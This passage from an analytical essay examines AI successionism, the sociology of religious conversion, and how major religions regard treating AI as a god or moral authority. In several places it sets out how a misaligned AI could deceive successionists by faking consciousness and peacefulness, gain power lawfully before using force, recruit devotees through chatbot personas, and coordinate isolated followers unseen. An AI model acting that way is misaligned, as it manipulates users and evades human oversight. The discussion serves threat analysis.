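| Scott Alexander | Conscious individuals with wide interests, who don't take over by force | Yes |
| De Garis's Cosmists | Godlike intelligence | No, if it is intelligent enough |
| Page, in Musk's account | AI survives | No |

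These conditions are only as useful as people's ability to check whether an AI meets them. A misaligned AI that wanted successionists' help would have a strong incentive to claim to be conscious, peaceful and wise. Many Spiralists already believe such claims from ordinary chatbots. Successionists may be easier to persuade than other people, since they already hope for a worthy successor and consider loyalty to humans a prejudice.

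Voluntariness is also easy to fake. An AI could win people's agreement by lying, or it could gain power through contracts and elections and use force only at the end. By the time it broke Sutton's rule, it might no longer need his approval. He also opposes fear-based, centralised control of AI, so he might resist safeguards against a misaligned AI without meaning to help one.

Another weakness is that very large stakes can lead a successionist to help an AI that she is almost sure is bad. Suppose she cares only about total value, and she gives a future under human control a value of 1 and a future under a worthy successor a value of 1,000. An AI asks for her help, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worthy and a 99% chance that it would create nothing of value. Helping has an expected value of 10, ten times that of a human future, so on these numbers she should help.

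The calculation changes if humans might build a worthy successor later. Let *p* be the probability that this AI is worthy and *q* the probability that people will create a worthy one if they refuse to help it now. *V* is the value of a worthy successor's future and *H* the value of a human one. Helping is better only if

*pV* > *qV* + (1 − *q*)*H*.

If *q*, the chance of a worthy successor later, is 10%, waiting is worth about 101, and she should refuse unless *p* is above roughly 10%. A successionist who expects AI developers to improve should therefore be patient. But if she thinks governments are about to ban advanced AI forever, *q* falls to zero and a *p* of just over 0.1% is enough. De Garis's Cosmists would therefore be most dangerous when they expected to lose to the Terrans for good.

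This reasoning won't persuade someone who thinks living people have rights that no amount of future happiness can outweigh. Barnett may reject forced replacement because he holds such a view, or because of the harm that force would do. If his objection is only to the harm, an AI might change his mind by offering him a large enough benefit in return.

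## Do new religious movements show how devotion to AI would grow?

Sociologists who spent time with new religious groups in the 1960s and 1970s found that people usually befriended members before adopting their beliefs. People seldom join such groups because arguments have convinced them. If devotion to AI grows in the same way, successionists' essays will attract many readers but very few committed helpers, and a chatbot that befriends its users might recruit more.

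### Friends first, beliefs later

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes how a tiny religious group on the American West Coast won its converts. The group, whose name the paper disguises, was an early American branch of the Unification Church. The church's Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, claimed to be the Messiah. His missionary, called Miss Lee in the paper, arrived in 1959 and gained only five fully committed converts in two years.

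Lofland and Stark concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

1. They felt a lasting and painful gap between the life they had and the life they wanted.
2. They understood their problems in religious terms.
3. They had not settled in any existing church and thought of themselves as seekers.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move, an illness or a failed exam.
5. They formed a close bond with a member, or already had one.
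6. They had few close ties outside the group, or those ties did not hold them back.
7. They spent time with committed members every day.

Someone who met the first six conditions became a "verbal convert", who sincerely professed the faith but did little for it. Daily contact with committed members turned a verbal convert into a "total convert", who gave the group time, money and labour. Miss Lee's first recruits believed for many months without doing much. After she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two others, they were soon giving the cause everything they had.

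People's membership in the group did not always match their belief in its message. A student named Lester entrusted his life to Miss Lee while he still had intellectual doubts about her message. Another student, newly married, felt drawn to the group, but it embarrassed his wife. One night before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true.

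Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts to a single group, and Lofland later complained that other researchers applied the model too widely. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the original, of groups ranging from Mormons to a UFO cult. Only two of the model's conditions, bonds with members and intensive contact, seemed indispensable for conversion. Even this result is rough, because each researcher defined the conditions differently.

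On this evidence, most people who find successionism persuasive will remain verbal converts. They may read the essays and go to a party in a mansion, but their friends think about other things. A survey that counted everyone who agreed with successionism would greatly overstate the number who would act on it.

Chatbots fit the model better. Shipley notes that people now ask them how to cope with grief and whether to leave a relationship, so users consult them at turning points in their lives. A chatbot is also more available than even Miss Lee was, since users can reach it at any hour. Family and friends may not notice what is happening, and so have no chance to object. Nobody knows whether a bond with a chatbot can lead to conversion the way a bond with a fellow believer can. Lofland and Stark's recruits saw other people give up their jobs and savings for the cause, and a chatbot cannot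 set that example.

### How many of the guests stayed?

In the 1970s, many British and American parents believed the Unification Church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and talk them out of their new faith. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the idea of brainwashing by following more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend one of the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), she reports that 90% did not join and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator (1984), which reviewed her book on the subject, about 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later.

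Out of every 1,000 guests, roughly 100 joined and 40 stayed. The guests had agreed to spend a weekend with the church, so they were already unusually open to it, and the general public would have been much harder to convert. Still, 4% is a high rate for a commitment that could mean giving up a career and marrying a stranger.

The high turnover also explains why the church was much smaller than it looked. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, many indignant listeners contacted the station, because they saw its members on every shopping street. Students in British Columbia told her there were hundreds of Moonies in the province, but she found only four after two days of searching. Students in Helsinki made the opposite mistake and assured her that Finland had no Moonies, though she had drunk coffee with five of them half an hour earlier.

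Estimates of an AI movement's size based on its posts could be too high or too low. A few busy accounts can make a movement look larger than it is, as they did in the #Keep4o protest, while users who never post are not counted. Barker got good numbers because she had a list of members and followed the same people for two years. A similar study of chatbots would follow a thousand users from their first long conversation with a persona and count how many were still devoted to it two years later.

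Low conversion rates are only mildly reassuring when the recruiter can talk to millions of people at once. If a persona converted one user in 10,000, a rate 400 times lower than the Unification Church's rate with its guests, ten million conversations with different people would still produce 1,000 followers.

### What helps a religion succeed

Most new religions stay small or disappear. After the conversion study, Rodney Stark asked why a few succeed. He noticed that almost every case study he read described a group that had failed or soon would. In *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998), he proposed ten conditions for success and applied them to the Mormons, who grew from six people in April 1830 to 9.4 million in 1995.

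One condition for growth is continuity with the culture people already know. A Christian who becomes a Mormon keeps the Bible and adds another book, but one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to start again with a different scripture. Chatbots are well placed to offer this continuity because they have learned from religious texts of every kind and, as Beth Singler told TechRadar, can speak fluently in religious language when a user steers them toward it. A chatbot can be an angel to a Catholic and an emerging cosmic mind to a physicist. Successionists also build on familiar ideas when they call AI humanity's child or compare a preference for humans to racism.

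Stark also argues that a successful religion must be strict, though not so strict that it cuts its members off from outsiders. He draws on the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who asked why churches that demand a great deal are often stronger than those that demand little. Iannaccone argued that demanding rules, such as giving up alcohol and a tenth of one's income, keep out free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides without contributing. Free riders might turn up for weddings and funerals but leave others to run the church. The rules also make membership more rewarding for those who remain, because a service is better when the hall is full and everybody sings.

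Stark's evidence comes from 430 Americans who identified as Latter-day Saints in surveys between 1972 and 1994. Of those who attended church every week, 91% identified strongly with the faith and none smoked. Of the rest, 25% identified strongly and a third smoked. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because weekly attenders would be more committed than other members in almost any church, even one with relaxed rules.

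Devotion to a chatbot usually costs no more than a subscription and can be kept private. Even a large number of users is therefore weak evidence of how many would make a sacrifice. A chatbot could privately demand sacrifices, which might drive away the half-hearted, but a user who obeyed alone would get none of the benefit that Iannaccone attributes to being among enthusiastic members.

Successful religions also need leaders whose authority members accept. Stark contrasts the Mormons, whose doctrine determines who becomes president, with New Age groups in which everyone's insights count equally, so nobody can say who should do what. Spiralism resembles the New Age groups because each user has their own AI persona and no persona outranks another.

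Finally, the group recruits through friendship, so members need close friends inside it and some friends outside it. Mormon missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors made one convert per thousand attempts. When they met someone by arrangement in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, they succeeded half the time. This is partly because people who accepted such an invitation were often already interested. Even so, a devotee whose only close companion is a chatbot has few people to invite.

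Stark suspects that missions do more to strengthen young Mormons' own commitment than to recruit new members, because missionaries find it hard to leave people they have persuaded to join. AI agents could take over the preaching, as the agent that founded Crustafarianism apparently did, and would work faster than any human. But human members would then miss the experience that strengthens missionaries' commitment.

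Stark's theory explains the Mormons' success better than it predicts the success of other movements. Jehovah's Witnesses are closer to ordinary Christianity and outnumber Mormons in Europe by 3.4 to 1, as he would expect. In Latin America, Mormons outnumber Witnesses by 2.3 to 1, which Stark explains by arguing that the region was never very Christian. That may be true, but a theory that can account for both results is hard to refute.

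### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose an AI movement has 2,000 members, about as many as Levandowski claimed for the revived Way of the Future. Each year it gains recruits equal to a share *r* of its members and loses a share *d*. After *t* years it has

*N*(*t*) = 2,000 × (1 + *r* − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>

members. On Stark's figures, the Mormons grew by an average of about 43% a decade between 1850 and 1990, counting births as well as converts. A growth rate of 40% a decade, or 3.4% a year, is therefore what one of the most successful new religions achieved. An online movement might recruit much faster, say 40% a year.

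Barker's study gives a rough guide to how quickly members leave. If 40 out of 100 joiners are still members after two years, about 37% of those remaining leave each year, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4.

| New recruits | Departures | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a decade | None | 2,800 | 3,900 | 5,500 |
| 40% a decade | 37% a year | About 30 | None | None |
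| 40% a year | None | 58,000 | 1.7 million | 48 million |
| 40% a year | 37% a year | 2,700 | 3,600 | 4,900 |

After these losses, a movement that recruits 40% a year grows slightly more slowly than the Mormons did. If it lost no members, it would include everyone on Earth in about 45 years, so no movement can keep up such a rate for long. Stark projected as many as 260 million Mormons by 2080, but the church has grown much more slowly since he wrote.

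The 37% departure rate is probably too high for an established movement, because people who have stayed for five years are less likely to leave than newcomers. It may be too low for a movement that depends on a single product, such as Spiralism, which grew within months but shrank abruptly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Chatbots may make it easier both to join a movement and to leave it.

### When the leader is a chatbot

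The German sociologist Max Weber used the term "charismatic authority" for power that comes from followers' belief in a leader's exceptional qualities. Such power is fragile because it belongs to one person. When the leader dies, followers have to attach the authority to something that lasts, such as an office, a family or a set of rules. Weber called this the routinisation of charisma.

The Mormons had to replace their founder, Joseph Smith, after a mob shot him in 1844. Most accepted Brigham Young as his successor, but others followed Sidney Rigdon, James Strang or, later, Smith's young son. Not counting converts from Britain, the church lost half its members between 1846 and 1852, although the hard journey west to Utah also played a part. The church recovered, and its doctrine now treats every president as a prophet, so the authority belongs to the office.

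Shipley applies Weber's idea of charisma to chatbots, using other scholars' term "generative charisma". A chatbot replies at once, remembers what the user has told it and sounds confident even on questions that have no correct answer, such as what a person's suffering means. With each exchange it can seem wiser and more perceptive. One example is GitaGPT, which offers personal guidance through AI avatars of the Hindu god Krishna.

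A human prophet preaches the same message to a crowd, whose members see one another's devotion. A chatbot talks to each follower separately and can tailor its message to each one. This makes followers easier to win over but harder to organise, because they may end up with different doctrines. They are also less likely to notice the chatbot contradicting itself, because they don't see what it told the others.

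The company that runs a chatbot can change its character, which no church council could do to a living prophet. Keane and Shapiro warn that malicious people could do the same to "godbots", chatbots that speak as gods, by inserting code. They report that chatbots speaking as Krishna on some apps have already advised killing unbelievers and have backed India's ruling party. A follower of such a chatbot is in practice obeying whoever controls the software, and may not realise when someone else takes control. A developer could also retrain a persona to discourage worship.

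A company can also retire a chatbot, but this differs from the death of a prophet because the company can bring it back. Followers who hope for its return have less reason to choose a successor or write down rules, and more reason to petition the company, as #Keep4o's supporters did. Spiralists' saved personas, which can outlive a particular model, are a step towards routinisation.

Movements with human leaders usually have decades to adapt. Barker's *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* describes how new religions tend to soften and make peace with the outside world as a second generation grows up. An AI movement may have to accept several new versions of its leader within its first few years.

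### When prophecy fails

A chatbot that makes promises will sometimes break them. A famous but probably mistaken study suggests that this could make its followers more devoted.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue believers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group, pretending to be believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that no saucer came and that Martin then announced a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Believers who had avoided publicity now sought it. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Winning converts would ease the discomfort, because people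 are reassured when others agree with them.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had recruited eagerly before the prophecy failed. Martin's closest follower, the doctor Charles Laughead, lost his job for promoting her teachings, and the researchers recorded in their notes that he and another member pressed a group of visiting boys to accept that they were among the few who would be saved. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

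The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", who seemed to have a special link with the aliens. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Another observer faked messages from space. Researchers and their paid helpers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, so it is hard to say what the believers would have done on their own.

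The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruitment was rather narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads went deeper into UFO belief after 1954. Kelly replies in his paper that Festinger set out to explain continued belief in the prophecy itself, and that a general belief in aliens is not evidence of this. Both are right about the facts, since Martin gave up the predicted date but still believed in aliens. A disappointed chatbot user might similarly stop believing one persona and then believe the next.

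*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) reviewed other cases and found that a failed prophecy most often ended the group. Earlier scholars had been more optimistic about groups' survival, partly because groups that survive are easier to find and study. Groups did better when their prophecy came from a source many people already accepted, such as the Bible, than when it came from a leader's private revelations. A persona's prophecies are an extreme form of private revelation, so a movement built on them would probably be fragile.

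Successionists are less exposed to failed predictions because most of them set no date. Stark thinks religions do best when nobody can test their doctrines, and "AI will one day deserve to inherit the Earth" is very hard to test. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares warnings of an AI catastrophe with a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and concludes that the warnings are of little use for making policy. But predictions about AI can come true even if they resemble prophecies, and people who expect superintelligence have watched AI systems improve year after year, whereas Martin never saw a saucer land.

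### Do successionist ideas spread because they are comforting?

Cognitive dissonance is also central to Jan Kulveit's explanation of why successionism might spread. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit treats ideas as things that compete for people's minds, so that an idea can spread because it comforts people, whether or not it is true. (Memetics is the study of ideas in this evolutionary way.)

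Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster but keep building it, and they also want to think of themselves as good. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes this conflict by letting them see their work as heroic instead of as a possible danger to everyone. It also comforts people who grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side.

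Successionism is one of several beliefs that can ease an engineer's worry about building AI. She can also tell herself that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Kulveit expects successionism to be less common than these beliefs. Chatbots might help spread it, because a persona that claims to be conscious and wins its user's protection is more likely to survive and be copied. But Kulveit thinks such personas mostly spread milder ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI.

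The essay offers quotations as examples but no measurements. One commenter fairly objected that one could write almost the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and Kulveit agreed that their ideas also deserved such an analysis. People can hold a true belief for comforting reasons, so Kulveit's account does not refute successionism, which several philosophers have reached by argument. Festinger's most famous case has been discredited. Other research still supports cognitive dissonance, so this does not refute Kulveit, but it is a reason to ask for direct evidence.

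Kulveit predicts that the pressure grows as people get closer to the development of human-level AI. Researchers could test this by surveying the same engineers before they join an AI company, a year into the job and after they leave. If the job creates the discomfort, support for successionism should rise after they join, especially among those who think AI is dangerous, and fall when they leave. If successionists simply like working on AI, their support should be high from the start.

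An experiment could test whether people adopt successionism because it comforts them or because its arguments persuade them. Researchers would give AI engineers a strong case that their work is dangerous, then offer a randomly chosen half something useful to do about it. If Kulveit is right, the engineers offered nothing should become more sympathetic to successionism, because they have no other way to ease their discomfort. If arguments matter more, a good rebuttal of successionism should change people's minds whether or not they feel guilty about their jobs.

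### Aum Shinrikyo and the peaceful majority

A movement's size is a poor predictor of how dangerous it is. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese new religion led by Shoko Asahara, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and many more in Russia. On 20 March of that year, five members released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo underground trains, while five others served as drivers. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. A small team of scientists and doctors had made the sarin. The ten attackers were about 0.1% of the Japanese membership, and most of the others, who had joined for yoga and meditation, knew nothing about the plan.

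Aum deliberately recruited scientists. It offered them spiritual powers and a grand purpose, as well as laboratories and money that a young researcher could not expect elsewhere. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had been a postgraduate student at the University of Tsukuba. Of the five men who released the gas, one was a heart surgeon and three had studied physics.

This is the most worrying comparison because devotion to AI attracts many technically skilled people. If a few founders or engineers at AI companies became committed to helping an AI system, they might matter more than thousands of Spiralists.

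But Aum was very unusual. Most people join a new religion for friendship, healing or a sense of purpose, and violence provides none of these. A group that wants to grow needs a decent reputation and friends outside, who may notice if something is wrong. Members who dislike where a group is heading can usually leave, as most of the Unification Church's recruits did. Aum stopped members from leaving freely. In 1989 its members killed a follower who wanted to leave. Later that year they killed a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son, so the inner circle then had several killings to hide.

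Clashes with the authorities can also turn deadly. In 1993, most of the Branch Davidians, a religious group in Waco, Texas, died when the FBI stormed their compound after a siege. The dead included 25 children whom the authorities had meant to rescue. Barker argues that officers failed to recognise how the members' strongly held beliefs would affect their reactions. She also found that people kidnapped by deprogrammers often went back to their movement more fanatical than before. A government could make the same mistake if it took a beloved AI system from its followers by force without first trying to understand their beliefs about it.

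### Devotion without a congregation

All of this research is about groups, and private devotion to a chatbot may never produce one. According to Stark, the early Christian gnostics remained a loose network because each pursued secret knowledge privately. A chatbot's devotees could be even more loosely connected, since they have no fellow members to befriend and no meetings to attend, and many may never learn that the others exist.

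This would make a human prophet's movement fail. Miss Lee had to move house to turn a handful of sympathisers into total converts, and nobody can do that for a million people. But a chatbot can spend every evening with each of its followers. A misaligned AI could give each follower a separate task and combine the results itself, so the followers would never need to meet. The sociology of religion offers little evidence on how many people would join such an organisation or how long they would stay.

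Such followers would also have only the AI to help them through doubt. When one of Miss Lee's recruits began to waver, firmer believers helped the recruit through what they called an "attack of Satan". A chatbot could offer the same support at any hour, but only while its operator kept it running unchanged. Switching it off might end the devotion, or it might finally bring the followers together, as the loss of GPT-4o did for many of its admirers.

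## What do established religions teach about treating AI as a god or moral authority?

Most people belong to a religion, and the largest religions have long held firm views on worshipping things that people make. Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid it. Many Hindus and Buddhists honour sacred images, but not because they consider the images intelligent. Religious leaders are more flexible about AI's role in moral and religious questions. Many let believers consult a machine but say a person must make the decision.

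A misaligned AI could benefit from anyone who did what it told them, whether they obeyed because they believed it was a god or only because its advice had always been good.

### Idols that can speak

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, contains a short argument against worshipping AI:

1. It is idolatry to put something that people made in the place of God.
2. AI may tempt people more than older idols did, because it can speak, or at least seems to.
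3. But human minds designed it, human writing trained it and human labour keeps it running.
4. So people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and they become slaves to their own work.

The note's second step refers to Psalm 115, which mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak, and to a verse in Revelation about an image that does speak and has people killed for refusing to worship it. Christians who read current events through Revelation are therefore more likely to see a talking AI that wants devotion as the enemy than as God.

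The third step may weaken as AI changes. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. But the note also has an argument that doesn't depend on how intelligent the idol is. It comes from the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the idol he makes because he is alive and the idol never was.

Anthony Levandowski wanted to call an AI a god because it would be vastly smarter than any human. Catholics, Jews and Muslims believe that God created everything, which makes even a brilliant machine part of creation. Believers who accept this won't have to reconsider it each time a better model comes out.

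In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal papal letter that ranks well above a note from Vatican departments. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter about industrial workers. The new encyclical's stated subject is "safeguarding the human person", so it approaches AI through human dignity. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* describes its scope and authority as the main advance on the earlier note.

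American evangelicals also reject treating AI as a god. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It accepts that AI will surpass people at some tasks, but declares that no technology can usurp God's power and that human worth does not depend on what people can do. Elder Gong, an apostle of the Latter-day Saints, or Mormons, likewise said in November 2025 that AI "is not and cannot be God", according to Deseret News (2026).

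Some evangelical arguments are more vulnerable to progress in AI. *Image and Artifact*, a 2026 statement intended to contribute to the church's thinking, describes general intelligence as "a projection and not a present reality". It also claims that a fluent machine understands nothing. A reader who had rejected AI worship mainly for these reasons might reconsider after using a very capable model for a few months. The statement's main argument, that only God can give life or a soul, is less vulnerable because no benchmark can test for a soul.

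An earlier statement of principles on AI directly contradicts successionism. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it in 2019, and Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) quotes it at length. The leaders denied that AI will ever equal humans in worth and said that nothing people create can "supplant humanity" as the bearers of God's image, so they did not fear the future. That confidence makes them hard to recruit as successionists, but it could also make them careless, because someone certain that God will not let machines replace humanity has less reason to guard against it.

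In Islam the relevant sin is *shirk*, associating anything with God. The Quran describes it as the one sin that God does not forgive, which scholars take to apply if the sinner dies without repenting. Praying to an AI would be greater *shirk*, as praying to an idol is. Scholars distinguish this from lesser forms, such as praying to impress other people.

Muslims disagree about where respect turns into *shirk*, the sin of worshipping anything besides God. Many Sufis, who follow Islam's mystical traditions, visit the tombs of holy men and ask them to intercede with God. Salafis, who want to return to the practice of the earliest Muslims, condemn this. Deep reverence for an AI guide would probably divide them similarly.

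### Bowing out of fear

Way of the Future's manifesto appealed to prudence as well as reverence, and Jewish law has considered a similar case. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, records a dispute between two fourth-century rabbis about a man who worships an idol out of love or fear. Abaye held him guilty because he had worshipped it. Rava held him guilty only if he had accepted the idol as his god.

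The medieval philosopher Maimonides followed Rava and took fear here to mean fear that the idol might do harm. The act was still forbidden, but it did not carry the penalty for idolatry. On this view, somebody who bowed to an AI only for fear that it might harm them would be doing wrong but, unlike a believer, would not be a full idolater.

A well-known Islamic tradition holds that obedience can be a form of worship. The Quran accuses some Jews and Christians of taking their rabbis and monks as lords. Adi ibn Hatim, a convert from Christianity, objected that Christians did not worship their monks. Muhammad reportedly replied that Christians worshipped them by accepting whatever they permitted or forbade, even against God's law.

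Scholars dispute how reliable the report is, but commentators have often used it. If it is accurate, a Muslim could commit *shirk* by letting a chatbot overrule God on what is right, even if he considers the chatbot an ordinary machine. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Taymiyya took a narrower view, holding that a person who follows a leader into what he knows is a sin is a sinner but not an idolater.

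### The golem

Jewish tradition also has an artificial man. In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava creates one and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. When the man does not answer, Zeira realises what he is and tells him to return to dust. Later writers called such a creature a golem. *Image and Artifact* notes that the familiar tale of the golem of Prague is largely a nineteenth-century literary creation.

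Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men that Jewish public prayer requires. One argument in favour was that the Talmud compares raising an orphan to giving birth and describes the deeds of the righteous as their offspring. Ashkenazi decided against it, reasoning that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed a golem if it could have served a purpose such as making up the ten.

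In the Talmud, Zeira recognized a golem because it did not speak, whereas a chatbot can speak. Later authorities have disagreed about whether speech and understanding would change a golem's status, and Gershon Hanoch Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi, was more open to the idea. They were debating whether a golem could count as a member of the congregation. Nobody proposed worshipping it or letting it lead, and the Talmud records no objection when Zeira destroyed the golem.

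### May a machine decide?

The 2019 evangelical statement approves of using AI "to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making", but its signatories deny that people can hand their moral responsibility to a machine, because only humans will answer to God for what they and their tools do. The Vatican also teaches that only humans can be morally responsible.

This rule makes clear who is to blame for a decision but is vague about how much influence an AI may have over it. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a nursing home and it lists things to consider, it has informed her decision. If it tells her what to do and she does it, she is still responsible, and no church document forbids her to ask. But after a hundred such answers, the chatbot may in practice be running her life, even though she made every choice herself.

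David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, praised the 2019 statement's theology but found it weaker on practical problems, Christianity Today reported.

Churches have drawn sharper lines around their own work:

- The Latter-day Saints do not let speakers use AI to prepare talks for their twice-yearly general conferences, and the church will not use AI to make images of deity. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI cannot replace divine inspiration or the work of seeking it.
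- The Southern Baptists' ethics commission advises preachers to study and pray over the text before they turn to AI, according to Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*.
- None of the eleven resolutions in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI. One said that digital tools cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and church members. Delegates adopted the resolution on gathered worship that June, as Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026) reports.

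Other Protestants have moved more slowly or in another direction. Juicy Ecumenism's *AI* (2025), a survey of church statements, found that the Anglican Church in North America and a conservative Presbyterian denomination had issued no statement by December 2025, while the United Methodists offered training on "harnessing AI for good". American Lutherans were still preparing their guidance in autumn 2025, according to Episcopal News Service's *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference* (2025). *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), the blog post that introduced *Image and Artifact*, says that evangelicals have reacted with alarm or enthusiasm but little good theology.

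Jewish law offers an unusually strong reason not to defer to a superior mind. In the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. He performs miracles to prove his point, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. By the same reasoning, a language model's greater knowledge would hardly entitle it to overrule a majority of rabbis.

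These teachings still allow people to use AI as a reference tool. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, told Religion News Service that a program trained on Jewish texts could help people understand Jewish law. He wanted users to know that the authority on the screen was artificial.

Muslims who want guidance on a religious question can ask a mufti, a qualified scholar, for a *fatwa*, an opinion on a particular situation. Unlike a judge's verdict, a fatwa does not usually bind the person who asked for it. Scholars traditionally expect a mufti to be learned, to have good character, and to understand the circumstances of the person asking. Although an AI may be learned, nobody can vouch for its piety.

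Dubai's Islamic affairs department nevertheless launched an automated service in 2019 to answer common questions about prayer. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, has been more cautious. It held an international conference in 2025 on training muftis for the age of AI, and its leaders treat AI as an aid to muftis, not a substitute for them. The two positions are largely compatible, because an automated service can look up the number of daily prayers, but a question about a failing marriage needs a person's judgement.

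### Consecrated images and a robot preacher

The word "idol" fits Hindu and Buddhist practice badly. When Hindus install an image in a temple, priests perform *prana pratishtha*, a ceremony that invites the deity to be present in the image. The presence may be temporary. At the festival of Ganesha, families honour a clay image for several days and then dissolve it in a river or the sea. Orthodox and Catholic Christians have a comparable idea about icons. The Second Council of Nicaea ruled in 787 that the honour people pay to an image passes to the person it depicts. Hindus disagree about images, and the Arya Samaj, a reform movement founded in 1875, rejects them.

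On this understanding, consecration makes an object holy, not anything the object can do. A consecrated stone is holier than the most intelligent computer if nobody has consecrated the computer. Levandowski's argument also fails here, though for a different reason than the Vatican's.

Indian courts treat a consecrated deity as a legal person that can own property, with a human manager acting for it. In 2019 the Supreme Court awarded a disputed site at Ayodhya to the infant form of the god Rama. A temple that installed an AI as its deity might seek the same status, though the court would be recognising the god rather than the software.

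In 2019, a robot called Mindar began preaching at the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto. It has a silicone face on a bare metal frame and represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. (A bodhisattva is a being who helps others while on the way to becoming a Buddha.) Kannon traditionally takes whatever form will help people, so the temple's priests could present a robot as one more form. Visitors who bow to Mindar are honouring Kannon, whatever they think of robots.

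Mindar recites a fixed sermon on the Heart Sutra, so the priests know everything it will say. A language model in the same body could give each visitor new instructions that no priest had read. Researchers at Kyoto University have already built "Buddharoid", a robot monk that gives advice based on Buddhist scriptures, according to Columbia News Service (2026). Visitors to a Mindar that ran on a language model would still revere Kannon, but as with the Krishna chatbots, they might be obeying whoever controlled the model.

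Machines can also perform rituals. ZME Science reports that robotic arms in India perform *aarti*, the waving of a lamp before a deity. The anthropologist Holly Walters told the outlet that robots do not get tired or forget, which helps if the ritual has to be exact. Other Hindus think the person matters. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, tested an AI that researchers had trained on more than 1,000 hours of his talks. He said it did very well but doubted that an AI could be a guru, according to the story that *America* republished. A guru is supposed to have lived the teaching and to pass it on as one lamp lights another.

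### Artificial clergy

Online, consulting an AI is already hard to distinguish from treating it as a religious authority. Yang Mun, an AI-generated character who appears as an elderly monk in a saffron robe, has more than 2.5 million Instagram followers, and his accounts sell books and a healing programme. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, could not find any notice on his page that he was artificial. In one video, Yang Mun told people with back pain to drink coconut water with olive oil and lime juice.

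"Rabbi Goldman", another AI character, gained over 1.5 million followers by promising to reveal what Jews know about money. Instagram removed the account, which had advertised a $9 guide. Navon called the character "a deep fake for antisemitism".

Labelling a religious chatbot as an AI helps, but does not always stop users from treating it as a spiritual authority. Shaykh AI, a chatbot based on the teachings of a Sufi in Vancouver, tells users that it is neither a human being nor a spiritual authority. In April 2024 the website Catholic Answers introduced "Father Justin", which it openly presented as an AI character. Even so, the chatbot took at least one user's confession and replied with what sounded like absolution, which only a priest can give. The organisation dropped the title "Father" and admitted that it had not expected anyone to ask a chatbot for absolution.

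These users did not have to worship the machine to trust it, because it was presented as a monk, a rabbi or a priest, the kind of figure their religion encourages them to trust. A misaligned AI that wanted religious followers could present itself the same way, and it would not need to found a new religion.

### What the experiments found

People tend to trust a preacher less when they know it is a machine. In the first of three studies of robot preachers, published in 2023, the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors to the Kodaiji temple who had heard a sermon from either the robot Mindar or a human priest. Those who heard Mindar found the preacher less credible and donated less to the temple. The researchers had not assigned the visitors at random, so the two audiences may already have differed.

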